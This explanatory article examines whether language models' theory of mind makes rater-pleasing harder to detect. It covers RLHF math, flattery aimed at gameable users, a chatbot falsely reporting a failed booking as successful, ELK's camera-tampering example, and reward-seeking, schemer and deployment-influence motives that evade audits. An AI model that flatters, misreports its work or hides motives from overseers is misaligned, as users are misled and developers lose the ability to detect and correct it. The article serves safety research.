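# Does better theory of mind make AI models' rater-pleasing harder to detect?

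## Raters, theory of mind and two kinds of detection

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on ratings. A person or another AI model judges the chatbot's answers, and training makes the kind of answer that scored well more likely. Ratings are an imperfect measure of quality, so a chatbot can also learn to raise its ratings without improving its answers, for instance by flattering the reader or reporting success on a task that failed. This is called rater-pleasing, or approval-seeking. The most common form is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a person more than the facts warrant.

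Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes, knows, wants or intends, and to predict from that what they will do. Language models have it to some degree, and a model that can work out what its rater believes and wants might tailor its answers to please that person. Flattery that goes only to people who like it, in the form they like, may be harder to notice than flattery that goes to everybody.

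### How ratings train a chatbot

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the usual recipe to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022. The recipe starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and raters say which of two answers they prefer. The developer uses a large set of these choices to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of text. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This loop repeats until performance stops improving.

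Write r(x, y) for the reward model's score of answer y to prompt x. The usual way of fitting it, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If the scores are equal, A wins half the time. With a one-point lead, A wins about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88%. Fitting means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

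This formula has no term for truth, so if raters tend to choose confident answers over correct ones, a well-fitted reward model gives the confident answers the higher score. The score depends only on the prompt and the answer, and it pools all raters' choices without identifying who made them. A chatbot trained against it can therefore tailor an answer to a particular person only through what the prompt reveals about that person. Developers know that the score is a proxy, and they usually subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from the model it started as. The penalty limits how far the chatbot can change to raise its score, but it doesn't make the score more accurate.

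Paid annotators compare answers side by side and follow written guidelines. End users mostly do neither. They rate single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and only 1–3% of users do so, according to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), a study of other signals such as mouse movement. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) say interest in such data is growing partly because it is free and partly because satisfied users are commercially valuable. This shift matters for rater-pleasing because the rater is now the person in the conversation, so everything users reveal about themselves while chatting is information about the rater.

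*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained at Meta to predict whether a user would give a message a heart, the "Love" reaction, which about 0.1% of messages receive. The model read up to ten turns of conversation before scoring a message. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use. The version trained hardest on the score received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness scores fell. Too much of this training could also lead a chatbot to end its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

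Thumbs-up ratings had a similar flaw in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on social chatbots in live use. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and not after an early clarifying question, so the reward model trained on these ratings favoured wordy answers over questions. The developers decided against training the chatbot directly on the reward model and instead used it as an additional score for selecting good training examples.

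The rater is increasingly a language model. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong model used as a grader, or automated rater, costs less than a cent. In constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic, a language model picks the better of two answers using a written principle. With rubrics, it checks an answer against a list of criteria for that prompt. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but not very biased, and model ratings are the reverse. People's mistakes partly cancel out, but a grader's quirk, such as the preference some language models show for their own writing, can recur across many ratings, which gives a chatbot many chances to learn it during training.

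### What theory of mind involves

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper on chimpanzees. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them to others lets us predict what others will do.

The classic test of theory of mind is a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because she still believes the marble is there. The story is useful because a child who merely reports where the marble is gets the question wrong. According to Leslie (1994), children understand it by about age four.

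Researchers also give language models harder versions, with beliefs nested inside beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move together, and knew they were all watching, that one event is enough to answer the question. On questions without this shortcut, four recent models averaged 73.5% with one layer of belief and 20.0% with four.

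A story like this gives a model all the facts it is then asked about. A chatbot talking with a real person needs a different ability, which is to infer what the person is like from cues such as vocabulary, a mention of a job or an anxious tone. Williams and colleagues found a stark case of this when they trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users who came to it as to a therapist. Some users' backgrounds hinted that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, while others' hinted that they made up their own minds. Only the gullible users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful wishes, and it learned to encourage those users and behave normally with the rest. Gullible users like these are gameable raters, meaning that they rate some bad answers above the good alternative.

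Pleasing someone also requires predicting which of two answers they will rate higher. Knowing that a user is a nurse does not settle whether she will welcome a correction about a drug dose. A model can also predict ratings without the belief tracking that stories like Sally's test. Meta's reward model predicted hearts from past reactions, and nothing in its training required it to track what anyone believed. (The 0.95 correlation is for average rates for whole versions of the chatbot, which are much easier to predict than one person's reaction to one answer.) A better score on stories like Sally's is therefore only indirect evidence that a model can predict its rater.

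### What counts as rater-pleasing

Rater-pleasing is behaviour that raises the rating without raising the quality that the rating should measure. A chatbot that pads its answers because padding scores well is rater-pleasing, even if it flatters nobody. Targeted rater-pleasing varies with what the model infers about the particular rater. Plenty of tailoring is harmless. A shorter explanation with fewer technical terms may be the better answer for a ten-year-old. Researchers commonly test for sycophancy by describing the user to the model and checking whether its answers change. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that this test can confuse harmless tailoring with targeted rater-pleasing.

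Researchers also disagree about what sycophancy is. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) defines it as matching the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. This definition works best where somebody knows the right answer. The paper found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Other researchers have extended the idea to conversations where no right answer exists. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) build on an account by Cheng and colleagues, who define social sycophancy as excessively preserving a person's positive self-image. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between getting on with the user and keeping to what is true, and sorts cases by what the model aligns with, how its answer shifts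 and how much harm follows. If a chatbot assures a man that he was right to stop speaking to his brother, its answer may be sycophantic by Cheng and colleagues' definition but hardly fits Anthropic's.

Measurements of sycophancy differ as much as its definitions. Batzner and colleagues count five main approaches: describing a persona, asking "Are you sure?", planting misleading keywords, pairing images with misleading text, and having a second language model judge the answers. None of the studies they reviewed checked whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. They would prefer researchers to use the term "agreeableness bias" for studies without this check.

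Rehani and colleagues have since run three studies in which a total of 877 participants read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's manner. The ratings fell into three facets, which the researchers named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Obsequiousness was associated with unfavourable views of the chatbot and excitement with favourable ones, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. Chatbots that seemed more sycophantic also seemed more empathetic. The participants were reading other people's conversations, so these results concern how flattery looks to a bystander. The user being flattered may see it differently, and that user is the rater when a model is trained on user feedback.

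### Detection by the rater and detection from outside

In-loop detection happens when the rater notices the behaviour while rating. Outside detection is detection by anyone or anything else, such as an auditor, a benchmark or a program that monitors conversations.

In-loop detection fails in an experiment by Williams and colleagues. A simulated user asks a chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. After training on user feedback, the chatbot often claims that the booking went through, and the user rates it well. Anyone who could read the tool's log would immediately spot the lie.

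Outside detection narrowly failed in a well-known case from April 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy, and it released the update based on the users' response. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

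The difference matters because in-loop detection feeds back into training. If raters notice a trick and mark it down, training steers the chatbot away from it. The tricks that remain are mostly ones that raters missed, or noticed and liked anyway. Outside detection therefore has to deal with behaviour that has already got past the raters.

### Three links, each of which can fail

For better theory of mind to make rater-pleasing harder to detect, three things have to hold:

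1. Models get better at modelling their raters.
2. Training turns that ability towards the rating.
3. The resulting behaviour is harder to detect.

A model that gets better at theory-of-mind story tests may not get better at predicting how raters will respond. It might track four layers of beliefs about beliefs in a story and still misjudge how a tired user will take a correction. It may also have little information about the rater, because a prompt reveals little about an annotator who didn't write it. End users write their own prompts, which reveal much more about them.

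Even a model that reads people well might not use the skill to win ratings. Understanding what a person needs is part of being helpful, and good raters reward it for that reason. Crude tricks may also win high enough ratings. "Bye! Sending Love!", for example, works on the average user and requires no insight. Other parts of training can also limit rater-pleasing. OpenAI believes its main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy until the April update weakened that signal. Some models may come to base their behaviour on what they believe their grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking, but the ability to model a rater does not by itself cause this.

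Targeting can make rater-pleasing harder or easier to detect, depending on how the auditor tests for it. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot could learn to single out gameable users even when they made up only 2% of the total. An auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations from such a population has about a 13% chance of seeing none with those users (0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times). If the auditor instead writes test prompts that contain none of the cues that mark a user as gameable, reading more answers will not help. But an auditor who knows which cue to vary can expose the targeting by sending the same request with and without it and comparing the answers. This test would not reveal uniform flattery, which does not depend on the cue.

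## Why training on ratings could reward a better model of the rater

Raters disagree about which answers are good. A chatbot that can guess who is rating can give each person the answer that person prefers, instead of picking one answer for everybody. Guessing well can raise its average rating, and training makes behavior that raises ratings more likely, so training could turn theory of mind towards pleasing raters.

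### The value of a cue

Let R(x, y, t) be the rating that a rater of type t gives to answer y to prompt x. A cue, c, is anything in the conversation that carries information about the type, such as a job title, an anxious tone or a request for reassurance. A chatbot that can't read the cue does best by choosing the answer with the highest rating averaged over all types:

V(no cue) = max over y of E[R(x, y, t)]

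A chatbot that can read the cue chooses afresh for each value of it. Its best average rating is

V(cue) = E[ max over y of E[R(x, y, t) | c] ]

where the inner average covers only the raters who show that value of the cue, and the outer average covers all the values.

V(cue) is never lower than V(no cue), because a chatbot can ignore the cue and give the answer it would have given without it. V(cue) is higher only if the cue sometimes changes which answer is best, so knowing the rater's type doesn't help if every type prefers the same answer.

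Theory of mind matters because a model that has more of it can learn more from the same words. A weak model may read "my sister thinks I'm overreacting" as only a statement about the sister. A stronger model may infer that the writer wants an ally, and predict a poor rating for any answer that takes the sister's side. The stronger model in effect has more information, which never lowers the best rating it can achieve because it can always ignore that information.

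The inequality is about the best rating a chatbot could get, which training may not reach. It applies to harmless tailoring as much as to flattery.

### A worked example

In this made-up example, ordinary raters score an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.3, while gameable raters score them 0.4 and 0.9. The table shows the average rating for three ways of behaving when 2% of raters are gameable and when 60% are.

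| Behaviour | 2% gameable | 60% gameable |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.792 | 0.56 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.312 | 0.66 |
| Flatters only gameable raters | 0.802 | 0.86 |

When 2% of raters are gameable and the chatbot has no cue to identify them, honesty earns a much higher average rating than flattery. With a perfect cue, the chatbot can flatter the 2% and stay honest with everyone else. This raises the average rating by only 0.01, but every gameable rater now gets a flattering answer, while none did without the cue.

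A real cue makes mistakes. Suppose it identifies both types with the same accuracy, a. Flattering a gameable rater gains 0.5 and flattering an ordinary one loses 0.5, so following the cue pays only if more than half of the people it marks as gameable really are. That requires

0.02 × a > 0.98 × (1 − a)

which means an accuracy above 98%. At 95%, only 28% of the people marked as gameable are gameable, and following the cue would lower the average rating to 0.777. At 99% it would raise it to 0.797. In this example, a chatbot that gets steadily better at reading people stays honest for a long time and then starts to flatter.

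As the cue improves further, flattery becomes rarer but also harder for raters to catch. When the cue is just above 98% accurate, the chatbot flatters about 4% of raters, and half of those are ordinary people who dislike it and give it low ratings. At 99%, it flatters about 3%, and a third of those dislike it. With a perfect cue, it flatters only the 2% who like it, so no low ratings warn the developer about the flattery.

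A cue can be useful without meeting the 98% threshold, which assumes that the cue is equally accurate for both types of rater. Suppose instead that 30% of gameable raters use a certain phrase and only 0.1% of ordinary raters do. About 86% of the people who use the phrase are then gameable, so flattering them is rewarded on average, even though the phrase misses most gameable raters. A chatbot could learn to respond to such a phrase without understanding the people who use it. Targeting may therefore need much less theory of mind than it seems to.

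An auditor who samples raters at random could easily miss this behaviour, whereas a single conversation would be enough if the chatbot flattered everyone. A sample of 20 raters has only a 33% chance of including a gameable one. A sample of 100 will usually include at least one, but the auditor still has to recognise flattery in an answer that the rater scored highly.

When 60% of raters are gameable, better modelling reduces flattery instead of increasing it. Without a cue that shows which raters are gameable, the chatbot does best by flattering everyone. With a perfect cue, it flatters only the 60% and answers the rest honestly. Following a cue earns higher ratings if the cue is more than 60% accurate. An auditor who counted flattering answers would report an improvement. But an auditor whose test prompts resembled those of the other 40% would have seen flattery before and would now see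 none, although most users would still receive it.

So the argument predicts that a chatbot with better theory of mind will direct any remaining flattery to the people who reward it, but not that the chatbot will flatter more.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The gameable raters in this example have unusual tastes, but a rater with sensible tastes will also reward a bad answer if they can't see its faults.

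*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an extreme version. A developer trains a model to predict what a set of cameras will show, then searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those plans tamper with the cameras. In the paper's running example, the cameras guard a diamond in a vault, and the footage could look the same if a thief had taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The prediction model may contain the information that the diamond is gone, so the developer trains a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what really happened.

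The developer trains the reporter on simple scenes, for which a person watches the footage and supplies the right answers about what happened. The developer hopes to get a direct translator, which puts the information in the prediction model into plain language. Training could instead produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. On simple scenes the person's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same score. Their answers differ only when the footage is misleading. In that case, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

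A human simulator uses theory of mind only to predict the rater's answers. If the rater sometimes labels a scene wrongly, the simulator scores better than the direct translator because it predicts the mistakes too. The developer can't identify the direct translator by its score, so the outcome depends on which one is easier to learn in training. Either could be easier. Translating a prediction model's internal states may be very hard, but simulating a person isn't trivial, and a model with poor theory of mind would do it badly. A model that has already learned to predict people for other reasons has much of what it needs to simulate the rater.

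Attempts to favour the direct translator have had problems. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the prediction model's internal state, on the grounds that a human simulator needs only the footage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of entries to a contest for solutions, gives a counterexample. A human simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose which of the events consistent with the footage to report. Its answers would vary as required but still be uninformative about the diamond. Another contest entry tried to make the reporter "mind-blind" by constraining its internal state so that it could not simulate the human. These worst-case arguments show that a training method could produce the wrong reporter, but they don't estimate how often it would.

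Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, applied similar reasoning to RLHF. They considered raters who see only part of what a model does, and training that treats their ratings as if they had seen all of it. They proved that if the model with the best ratings isn't the best model, it makes its failures look better than they were, spends too much effort displaying successes the rater would otherwise have missed, or both.

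Theory of mind could help a chatbot get higher ratings by letting it lie only to raters who won't check its work. Suppose the chatbot has failed a task. Raters who don't read the log give 0.9 to a false report of success, raters who do read it give 0.1, and everyone gives 0.4 to an honest admission of failure. If the chatbot can't tell the raters apart, lying gets a higher average rating than honesty as long as fewer than 62.5% of them read the log. If it can tell them apart, it gets the highest average rating by admitting failure to those who read the log and lying to the rest. So if 80% of raters read the log, better modelling would turn an honest chatbot into one that lies to a fifth of its raters.

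Hiding a failure is much closer to the story of Sally and her marble than flattery is. A chatbot has to predict somebody's taste to flatter them, but to hide a failure it has to keep track of the rater lacking information it has, which is what false-belief stories test.

### How training amplifies agreement

An opinion in the prompt is the most common cue to a rater's wishes and the easiest to read. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's false belief. The user may state the belief or imply it, for example by asking why "so-called experts" lie about climate change.

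They start from the standard idealised result for RLHF, in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The reward model's score is r, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher. Agreement then rises to 54% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 2.

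Real answers vary within each group, and the exact rule allows for that:

change in the probability of agreeing = p₁ p₀ (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of agreeing and correcting before training, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is the rescaling factor. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If a model is sure of its facts and almost never agrees with the false belief before training, p₁p₀ is close to zero, so training has little agreement to amplify.

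When training optimizes weakly for the score, only average scores matter, so agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. When it optimizes strongly, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average. Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern for best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, with no further training. Increasing N has much the same effect as increasing β.

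The reward model learns to prefer agreement from raters, but this depends on the average log-odds with which they choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one, so a simple majority preference isn't enough. For example, if there are ten possible corrections, raters might prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time against each of nine, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is unusually good. The average log-odds would then be about −0.1, which slightly favours correction because the one excellent correction outweighs the nine mediocre ones.

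The bias in this analysis is a preference for whatever view the user has expressed, so it can operate on both sides of the same dispute. Ratings of equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing prompts can still teach a reward model to favour agreement. To agree with a user, the chatbot then has to work out what the user believes. That is easy when the user states the belief, but when the user only hints at it, a chatbot with better theory of mind is better able to infer it and agree.

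Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models have this bias by taking factual questions and adding a user's wrong belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then tested whether this gap predicted a chatbot's behaviour under best-of-N sampling. As N grew, the chatbot became more sycophantic on prompts where the endorsing answers had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest.

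These results are good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence about how much sycophancy ordinary training creates, because the researchers instructed a model to write the endorsing answers, which an ordinary chatbot might rarely produce. The reward models also preferred the correction on most prompts.

The paper also derives a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. For a single prompt, the penalty that just stops agreement from increasing is

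λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀))

In the example where agreement scored one point higher, λ is one point, which cancels the advantage and leaves agreement at its original 30%. This changes the trained model less than any other way of preventing an increase, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy that was there before training.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The penalty needs a detector that can tell when an answer agrees with a false belief, and an answer can agree subtly, such as through which facts it mentions. A chatbot trained to score well may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

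Targeting also makes agreement harder to penalize. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, so the paper proposes a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average. But if agreement falls slightly among the 98% of users who don't much care for it and rises sharply among the 2% who do, the average may not move. To rule this out, a developer would have to check groups of users separately, and would first have to know which groups to check.

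### From particular tricks to a general habit

So far, the chatbot has adapted to raters without necessarily having any goal concerning them. It could have learned only to respond to certain words with a certain kind of answer. Some researchers worry that a model could learn the more general strategy of inferring what its grader wants in every new situation.

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward-hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. In a famous case of reward-hacking, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles because that earned points. It had no concept of a reward, so it could not have been reward-seeking. In the other example, a model notices that it could cheat on a programming task by writing code that passes only the specific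 tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and does the work properly. This model is reward-seeking without reward-hacking. It behaves faultlessly as long as it expects the grader to notice cheating, so a test of behaviour alone would not reveal its motive.

The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explain how such a habit might spread. On each attempt at a task, an imaginary learner either thinks about what will earn reward or uses a habit specific to that task. The approach that earns more reward becomes more frequent, and each approach improves with practice. On a single task, thinking about reward becomes the more common approach if it works better from the start, or if the learner improves at it fast enough to overtake the specific habit.

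Training on more tasks can favor thinking about what the grader wants over habits that work only in some tasks. Ending messages with "Sending Love!" may please raters in friendly chat but is no use in a programming task. Thinking about what the grader wants could help in both, so practice on one task carries over to the other. In the model, even a learner that starts out very unlikely to think about reward ends up doing so if it trains on enough different tasks. This assumes that thinking about reward gives some advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the specific habits do.

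Both assumptions are open to question, and the post describes several others as unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't improve the reward-seeking approach. One commenter pointed out that the model leaves out the effort of learning to reason about reward. If that reasoning is useful only to a learner that can already do the task, it might be better to put the effort into the task itself.

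Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a method for measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on real language models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This matters for theory of mind because developers train chatbots on many different tasks and raters, and a model that can work out what an unfamiliar rater wants has a strategy it can use with all of them.

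Training doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce an experiment in which further reinforcement learning had made a model side more with its grader. The effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after training on tasks with checkable answers.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers behind the camera example, calls a model that seeks its raters' approval above all else a "sycophant". Such a model will be blunt if its raters hate flattery. She contrasts it with a "schemer", which seeks approval only as a means to some other goal. Later work on reward-seeking draws on her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*.

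Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides this territory further, according to what exactly the model is after:

- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants the highest reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share one reward.
- A return-on-the-action seeker wants the strongest reinforcement for the single action it is taking. If the only reward comes at the end, it behaves just like a model that cares about the whole episode.
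- A deployment influence seeker wants to be the model that the company ends up using, and will give up reward to achieve this.

The distinctions matter because some of these motives would be much easier to discover than others. Developers could try an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model control over its own training in a sealed environment. A model that cares only about reward on the episode should accept and set its reward to the maximum, even knowing that this will reveal its motive. A model that seeks influence through deployment should decline, because developers wouldn't deploy a model that accepted. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and Redwood Research thinks it quite plausible that the model won't.

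Developers could also keep some of their best ratings out of training and look for cases where a model does well by the training ratings and badly by the reserved ones. But if a company then trains away every sign of reward-seeking it finds, it may be left with a model whose motives don't produce such signs. The post's appendix adds a motive closer to ordinary rater-pleasing, in which a model wants above all for its work to look good to the developer and never give the developer a reason to fix it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares the results of increasingly sophisticated efforts to look good to a Potemkin village.

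These are idealised characters, and according to the post, real models are likely to have blurred and mixed motives. But the comparison suggests that theory of mind would matter most for detection when a model wants to avoid notice, because it then has to predict what its developers will check, what they already suspect and how they will interpret what they find. A model that takes any reward on offer doesn't need to think about what they will conclude.

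### Where the argument could fail

The same understanding that lets a chatbot flatter people can also help it tell them the truth. The gameable raters give honest answers 0.4 and flattery 0.9, but perhaps they dislike a blunt tone and would give 0.7 to an honest answer that acknowledged their feelings first. A chatbot that worked this out would gain only 0.2 by flattering them, instead of 0.5. With 2% gameable raters and a cue equally accurate for both types, the accuracy above which flattery raises the chatbot's average rating would go from 98% to about 99.2%. If the tactful answer got more than 0.9, flattery would never raise the average. How often people who reward flattery would be just as happy with tactful honesty is an empirical question that can't be settled by the formal argument.

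Another objection is that the gain from targeting may be too small for training to pick up. In the example where 2% of raters are gameable, perfect targeting raises the average rating from 0.792 to 0.802. If these were the shares of users who clicked a thumbs-up, a developer would need roughly 25,000 ratings of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

However, many training methods compare several answers to the same prompt. When the prompt comes from a gameable rater, the flattering answer scores 0.5 higher than the honest one, which is a large difference. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues use, the probability of each answer depends only on the scores for that prompt, so the prompt's rarity doesn't matter. The penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't particularly discourage rare flattery either, because it applies only to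 prompts where the chatbot's behaviour changes.

Real training is messier, because the chatbot must sometimes give a gameable rater a flattering answer before training can reinforce that behaviour. It also has to learn to treat the two groups differently while 98% of its training pushes it towards honesty, and what it learns from the larger group may affect how it treats the smaller one. Still, the experiment by Williams and colleagues showed that a small group can be enough, even when only 2% of users are gameable. The small gain in the average rating is, if anything, more of a problem for the developer, who could watch the overall ratings closely and still miss the change.

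The strongest limit on the argument is that there may be no cue to the rater's type. If a company sends each prompt to a randomly chosen annotator, V(cue) and V(no cue) are equal, and the chatbot can't infer which type of rater it has, even with perfect theory of mind. Proposals to hide raters from the model rely on this. The chatbot can still learn what annotators like on average, including answers that support the user.

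When the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, the prompt again contains a cue to the rater's beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes chatbots more sycophantic, because people with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that share it, while an independent annotator may not have the same misconception. They haven't tested the conjecture, but the value-of-a-cue argument gives a reason to expect the same effect. Companies that replace paid annotators with user feedback are removing the main obstacle to targeting.

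## What theory-of-mind benchmarks measure, and how scores have moved

A chatbot can use the cues in a conversation only as well as it understands them. Most of the evidence on how well language models understand people comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Many build on the story of Sally and her marble. Scores have risen quickly since 2020, but a small change to a test can move a model's score by tens of points, so a score means little unless you know how the researchers obtained it.

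### Early false-belief results

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested several models on 40 false-belief tasks. Models from before 2020 solved almost none of them. The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40%, roughly as many as a three-and-a-half-year-old. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as a six-year-old.

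Kosinski's final paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), reports less steady progress. Each task consisted of eight stories, and a model had to get all eight right. Six were controls in which the character's belief was true, so a model that had only learned to name the place where the object used to be would fail. Two models newer than the one that had scored 70% solved only 20% of the tasks, probably because of the controls. GPT-4 solved 75%, again the level of a six-year-old.

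Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, showed that tiny edits to the tasks could undo the models' successes. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe one of these edits in *Understanding Large Language Models*. In the usual story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5's answers did not reflect the change in what the person believed. He argued that researchers should start sceptical and give such failures more weight than a high average score.

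However, the failures may have had little to do with reasoning about beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container story a step at a time. They found that models often failed to recognise that someone who looks at a transparent container can tell what is in it. Stating this outright fixed many of the errors. This partly defends the models' theory of mind, but predicting a real person also requires that kind of common sense.

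*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did badly at spotting a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without realising it, while Llama 2 beat people on that test. Follow-up tests reversed the apparent ranking of the two models. GPT-4 could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to an answer, and Llama 2 may only have tended to assume that people don't know things, which is correct in a faux pas.

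These were mostly published tests, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training. *ToMBench* (2024) used newly written questions, on which GPT-4 scored 75.3%, compared with 86.1% for people.

### Broader tests and bigger models

By late 2025 the older kinds of question had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions based on 46 kinds of task from psychology. Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored over 80%. GPT-5.1 also helped to write the questions, so its score may be slightly inflated. On tasks that earlier benchmarks had used, average accuracy on individual questions clustered between 90% and 100%.

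The models did best on emotions, desires and non-literal language, mostly scoring between 80% and 95%. They did worst on perception, such as working out what a scene looks like from where somebody else is standing. Their median score there was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Within desires, accuracy averaged about 95% on stories about several people's desires but only about 60% on the "yummy-yucky" task. That task, which tests whether a model understands another person's likes and dislikes, is the more relevant one for predicting raters.

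Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, studied how model size affects false-belief reasoning in 41 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They stopped each story at a phrase such as "John thinks the book is in the" and compared the probabilities the model gave to "box" and "basket". In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities shifted reliably depending on whether John had seen the book being moved. The best models chose the right place 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people.

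Models with ten times as many parameters tended to score about 8 percentage points higher. Neither the amount of training text nor training to follow instructions had a clear independent effect. This is a rough trend among small models, since the largest had only about 32 billion parameters and the best-scoring had 13 billion. Still, it suggests that developers unintentionally improve theory of mind by building larger models.

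### How many layers a question really needs

Some benchmarks make questions harder by putting beliefs inside beliefs, as in the question about Amy, Ben, Carol, Dan and the cake. You et al. measure how much such a question requires by counting the separate events its answer depends on, and they call this count the question's effective order.

To calculate it, split the question into a series of shorter ones: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on up to the whole chain. Then find the latest event that settles each one. If s₁ is the event that settles the question about Amy alone, s₂ the event for Amy and Ben, and so on for all k people, the effective order is the number of different events:

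r = |{s₁, s₂, …, s_k}| ≤ k

If all four watched the last move together, r is 1.

Now suppose all four see the cake go into the fridge. Dan leaves, and the other three see it move to the table. Carol leaves, and Amy and Ben see it move to a shelf. Then Ben leaves, and Amy sees it move to the oven. Amy thinks the cake is in the oven. She thinks Ben thinks it is on the shelf, and she thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks it is on the table. She also thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is in the fridge. Each answer depends on a different event, so r is 4.

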